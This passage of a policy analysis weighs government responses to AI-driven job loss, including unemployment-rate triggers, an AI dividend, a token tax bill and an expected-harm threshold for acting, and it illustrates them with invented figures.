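Neither kind of insurance would help graduates who were never hired, because both are based on a previous wage. This gap is serious because the evidence of AI's effects so far is mostly about hiring. Molly Kinder of Brookings has suggested that the government give employers incentives to hire young people, according to Platformer. Such a policy would depend more on the missing data than insurance would, and Gimbel warns that the government could help beginners and then find that mid-career workers were the ones in trouble.

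Steering the technology requires the most knowledge. Officials would need to know how today's AI affects jobs, how a different design would affect them, and whether a given policy would lead companies to choose that design. Better employment data would help mainly with the first, so waiting for it would leave most of the uncertainty about steering.

### A trigger based on unemployment

Lawmakers can also agree on a response now and tie its start to a statistic. Alex Bores, a candidate for federal office, proposed an "AI dividend" that would begin only if AI "meaningfully displaces" American workers. He compared it to fire insurance, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), but displacement by AI is harder to verify than a fire. Third Way, a center-left think tank, would expand unemployment benefits automatically when layoffs spike, a trigger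 that is easier to measure.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill tied to the unemployment rate, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). If the rate exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, federal grant programs, loan programs and regulators would have to give priority to employment in their decisions.

To see what such a trigger could miss, suppose it also released $10,000 in income support and retraining for each person who had lost a job. In this example, the labor force is 170 million, about the size of the US labor force, and unemployment starts at 4.3%.

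| What happens (invented figures) | Unemployment rate | Does the trigger work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces 3 million people | 6.1% | Yes, they get $30 billion |
| AI displaces 1.5 million people | 5.2% | No, they miss out on $15 billion |
| A recession unrelated to AI puts 3 million people out of work | 6.1% | False alarm, costing $30 billion |

The unemployment rate is the same in the first and last rows, so the trigger doesn't distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. The false alarm wouldn't waste all the money, because people who lose jobs in a recession need income too. If half the money went on retraining people whose old jobs later came back, about $15 billion would be wasted.

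The trigger is slow even when it works. If unemployment rose above 5.5% in January and stayed there, the second quarter above that level would end in June, and the June figure would come out in July. By then, someone laid off at the start of January would have used up 26 weeks of unemployment benefits.

A 5% threshold would catch the 1.5 million displaced workers in the second row, but it would also respond to milder recessions. More sensitive indicators sometimes give false alarms. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It signaled one in July 2024, but the main indicators economists use to date recessions were not consistent with a recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*. Claudia Sahm, the economist who devised the rule, also didn't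 believe there was a recession.

A trigger tied more closely to AI would bring back the disputes about measurement. Suppose Congress had chosen the gap in young people's employment in the Stanford payroll study and set the threshold at 15%. The study's simple measure had reached that level by July 2025, but its fully adjusted estimate was still far below it in June 2026. Congress would have to settle an argument among economists before it could write the law.

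Three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. The tax could raise a lot even if AI companies are wrong about replacing millions of jobs, because they would owe it on sales, and AI that makes workers more productive could sell very well. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that it would raise little in that case. The rates would also rise if a recession unrelated to AI pushed unemployment above 5%.

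GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* describes the same two risks. Governments could misallocate resources by overreacting, or leave workers without support by preparing too little. How sure a government should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that AI is displacing workers, *F* the harm from acting when it isn't, and *M* the harm from not acting when it is. Acting has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

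Suppose a missed alarm costs $45 billion, because 1.5 million people each lose $30,000 in future earnings that early help would have saved. If a false alarm wastes $15 billion, the government should act when it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that AI is responsible. If it offered only income support and a false alarm wasted $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 10%. If it restricted AI itself and a false alarm cost $135 billion in lost growth, the threshold would rise to 75%.
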